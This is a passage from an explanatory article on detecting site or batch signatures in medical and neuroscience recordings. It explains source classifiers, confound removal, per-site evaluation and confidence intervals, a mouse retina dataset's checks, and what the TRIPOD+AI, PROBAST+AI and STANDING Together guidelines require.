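A team can test a suspected cue in two ways. Giving a classifier only that cue shows whether the cue is enough to identify the source. Removing the cue from every recording and training a new classifier shows whether the cue is necessary. The two results may differ. For example, Altman's classifier could still identify the source after a filter had weakened the mains hum.

The second test needs a new classifier trained on the filtered recordings. A classifier trained before filtering may fail only because the filtered recordings differ from its training data, and retraining may reveal another cue to the source that the first classifier didn't need to use.

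| Suspected cue | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| Recording length | Cut every recording to the length of the shortest |
| Sampling rate | Filter all recordings to the same frequency range, then resample them to one rate |
| Mains hum | Remove everything above about 40 Hz, or apply the same 50 Hz and 60 Hz notch filters to every recording |
| Voltage scale | Standardise each channel |
| Rounding of voltages | Round all recordings to the coarsest step in the pool |
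| Electrode layout | Keep only the shared channels and give them a common reference |

These changes can also remove signs of disease, so the team should check how they affect the diagnostic model. The new source classifier should be at least as flexible as the diagnostic model, because a linear classifier can miss signatures that remain after a correction, as one did after ComBat.

The search may also fail to find the signature's cause, as it did for the Danish and British cohorts. An unexplained signature could still affect diagnosis, and the remaining steps measure that possible effect without requiring a known cause.

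### From the source to the diagnosis

A team that predicts several diagnoses needs a source-only baseline for each, because the source can predict one diagnosis well and another not at all.

The diagnostic model then needs an AUROC within each source and another on sources left out of training. An invented report for hospitals A and B might contain these results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
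| Source accuracy, always guessing one hospital | 50% |
| Source accuracy from age and sex | 58% |
| Source accuracy from the diagnosis | 69% |
| Source accuracy from the signal | 94% |
| Source accuracy from the signal, negatives only, 600 from each hospital | 92% |
| AUROC for the disease from the source alone | 0.79 |
| AUROC of the diagnostic model, pooled random split | 0.86 |
| AUROC of the diagnostic model within A | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) |
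| AUROC of the diagnostic model within B | 0.68 (0.55–0.81) |
| AUROC of the diagnostic model at a third hospital, left out of training | 0.69 |

The team could conclude from these results that recordings from A and B differ even among people without the disease, and that age and sex are unlikely to account for most of the difference. It could also conclude that the pooled score of 0.86 is a poor guide to how well the model separates patients at either hospital. It could not conclude that the model uses the hospital's signature, because more severe disease at A could also lead the model to rank A's patients above B's.

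The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals from a standard approximation, and they assume one recording per patient. The interval for B is four times as wide as A's because B has only 20 positive cases. Without the intervals, a reader might take the difference between 0.71 and 0.68 to mean that the model works better at A.

The report should also describe the test in enough detail for others to repeat it, including the batch unit, the version of the signal given to the classifier, how the team split the data, and the type of classifier. It should give the accuracy for each source as well as the overall accuracy.

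### What each combination of results allows a team to claim

The two conditions for a shortcut, a recognisable source and unequal prevalence, give four possible combinations.

| Source recognisable? | Prevalence | What a team can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unequal | A shortcut is available, and the source-only baseline shows how well it would work by itself | Whether the diagnostic model uses it |
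| Yes | Equal | Knowing the source alone does not help to predict the diagnosis | Whether differences between sources add noise or shift the model's predicted probabilities |
| No | Unequal | The test found no signature through which a model could exploit the difference in prevalence | Whether a stronger classifier or a fuller version of the signal would reveal one |
| No | Equal | The test found neither of the conditions for this shortcut | Whether smaller units, such as devices, differ in signature and prevalence |

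If the classifier can recognise the source, the team needs to report results within each source, because the pooled score can be too high when prevalence differs between sources and too low when it is equal. Whatever the result, the team cannot claim that its data have no batch effects or that the model will work at a new hospital. Only a test at a hospital left out of training can address the second claim, and its result applies only to that hospital.

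"Equal" and "unrecognisable" are matters of degree. A source-only AUROC of 0.51, as for the two Mount Sinai departments, is close enough to equal for most purposes. A source score near chance means little unless the test was large enough to detect a signature. For two sources of equal size and n independent test recordings, the smallest true accuracy that a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time is roughly

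0.5 + 1.24/√n.

That is 0.62 with 100 recordings, 0.56 with 400 and 0.525 with 2,500. Reporting this figure with a null result lets readers see how strong a signature the test could have missed.

The same figure gives a rough idea of the possible harm. If the classifier for A and B had scored at chance on 400 test recordings, the check could easily have missed a true accuracy of 0.56. By the formula for an imperfect source classifier, guessing the hospital with that accuracy would give a source-only AUROC of about 0.54, compared with 0.79 for perfect recognition. The difference in prevalence would then be a minor concern, unless the diagnostic model recognises the hospital much better than the source classifier does.

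### Source checks in a mouse retina dataset

Curators can run many of these checks before anyone trains a model on their data. Gonschorek, Oesterle and colleagues (2026) published such checks with their recordings in *A large-scale dataset of functional mouse ganglion cell layer responses*. The recordings come from the isolated retinas of 155 mice without a retinal disease, so there is no diagnosis to predict. But the dataset is a good example of nested batch units, because eight experimenters at one university recorded it over nine years on three microscope setups.

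The team filled cells with a dye whose brightness changes with their activity, then measured the brightness about eight times a second while a projector showed a flickering light and a moving bar. The dataset covers more than 80,000 cells. For the source checks, the team kept only the cells that responded reliably and described each by 291 measurements of its average response. They scaled every response to the same maximum so that a classifier could not use overall brightness to identify the source.

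They trained random forests of 1,000 trees to predict facts about the recording from a single cell's response. For most tests, they put about 80% of the cells in the training set and the rest in the test set, keeping all cells from the same recording date in the same set. They equalised the class sizes and repeated each test 20 times with different splits.

| What the classifier predicted | Accuracy | Chance |
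|---|---|---|
| Which of three setups | 59.6% | 33.3% |
| Younger or older mouse | 59.0% | 50% |
| Male or female mouse | Close to chance | 50% |
| Upper or lower part of the retina | Close to chance | 50% |
| First or third area scanned | Close to chance | 50% |
| Which of two experimenters | Up to about 66% | 50% |
| Which of two dates, same experimenter | Mostly 55–70% | 50% |

Gonschorek and colleagues first tested whether a classifier could recognise which setup a recording came from. It could, so they restricted all the later tests to the setup with the most recordings. A classifier could then no longer recognise an experimenter by the equipment, but the later results may not apply to the other two setups.

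The age result shows how a batch effect can look like biology. The classifier predicted age less well when the team tested it on recordings from an experimenter who was not in the training data. They concluded that much of the apparent age signal came from differences between experimenters, who presumably recorded mice of different ages. In the same way, a model can appear to detect a diagnosis when it is actually recognizing which hospital the data came from.

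Gonschorek and colleagues could not use unseen dates to test whether dates were recognisable. Instead, they trained the classifier on cells from one area of a retina and tested it on cells from another area of the same retina. But both areas came from the same mouse, so the classifier may have recognised the animal rather than the conditions that day. They therefore describe the result as evidence of structure in the dataset, not as a purely technical batch effect.

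These accuracies are lower than the 97% for the five ECG collections, but each prediction used only one cell, and an average session has about 500. Combining the predictions for all cells in a session might identify the setup much more reliably. The original research project could also be a batch unit, since the dataset combines recordings from seven projects, but the team did not test that attribute.

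### What reporting and appraisal guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist of 27 main items for reporting medical prediction models. These include the number and location of the centres, and any differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. Where applicable, they also include the sample size and the number of people with the outcome in each data source, which are enough to calculate a source-only baseline.

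TRIPOD+AI does not require evaluation by site. Under one item, researchers describe "if and how" they dealt with differences in performance between groups such as hospitals. Under another, they report the results only "if examined". Researchers who never compared hospitals could follow the checklist by saying so. No item calls for a source classifier. This fits the checklist's purpose, since Collins and colleagues state that it covers how to report research and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model.

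*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool for judging the quality of a study, has 16 questions about how a team developed its model and 18 about how it evaluated the model. Several concern possible causes of a source signature. They cover whether the team measured and processed the predictors, and defined and assessed the outcome, in a similar way for all participants. Another is about whether the team avoided leakage between training and test data, which would include duplicates on both sides of a split.

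None of the 34 questions covers results by site or a source classifier. A study that uses a pooled random split can also still get a low-risk rating overall. Moons and colleagues write that a lack of external validation may put the analysis at high risk of bias, but that an assessor may still rate the whole evaluation as low risk if the dataset was large, the team validated the model internally and the assessor has no concerns about the other areas. Differences in equipment or labelling should count as a concern, but an assessor can only consider them if the study reports them.

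Good dataset documentation would make those differences easier to find. The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) present in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, include 18 for the people who create health datasets. Many would help with a source check:

- The dataset summary should explain how users can tell individuals apart, particularly if some have several records. Users need this to split by patient, and the 2021 PhysioNet Challenge data did not provide it.
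- Documentation should describe where the data originated, which existing datasets the curators drew on and how they combined them. This would help users find overlapping records.
- For datasets collected over time, it should describe changes in devices, sensors and software, which would help users to choose a batch unit.
- It should explain how curators produced the labels and which labels are at high risk of bias.

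One of the 18 recommendations is that curators include the results of any formal assessment of bias they have already made. Training a source classifier is not itself on the list, but the results of a source check like the one for the retina dataset would fit under this recommendation. Including them would save each later user from repeating the check.

Leinonen and colleagues want source classification to become standard practice. The published examples are weak evidence of how often teams run the check in ordinary diagnostic research, because many come from studies of bias or transfer between hospitals.
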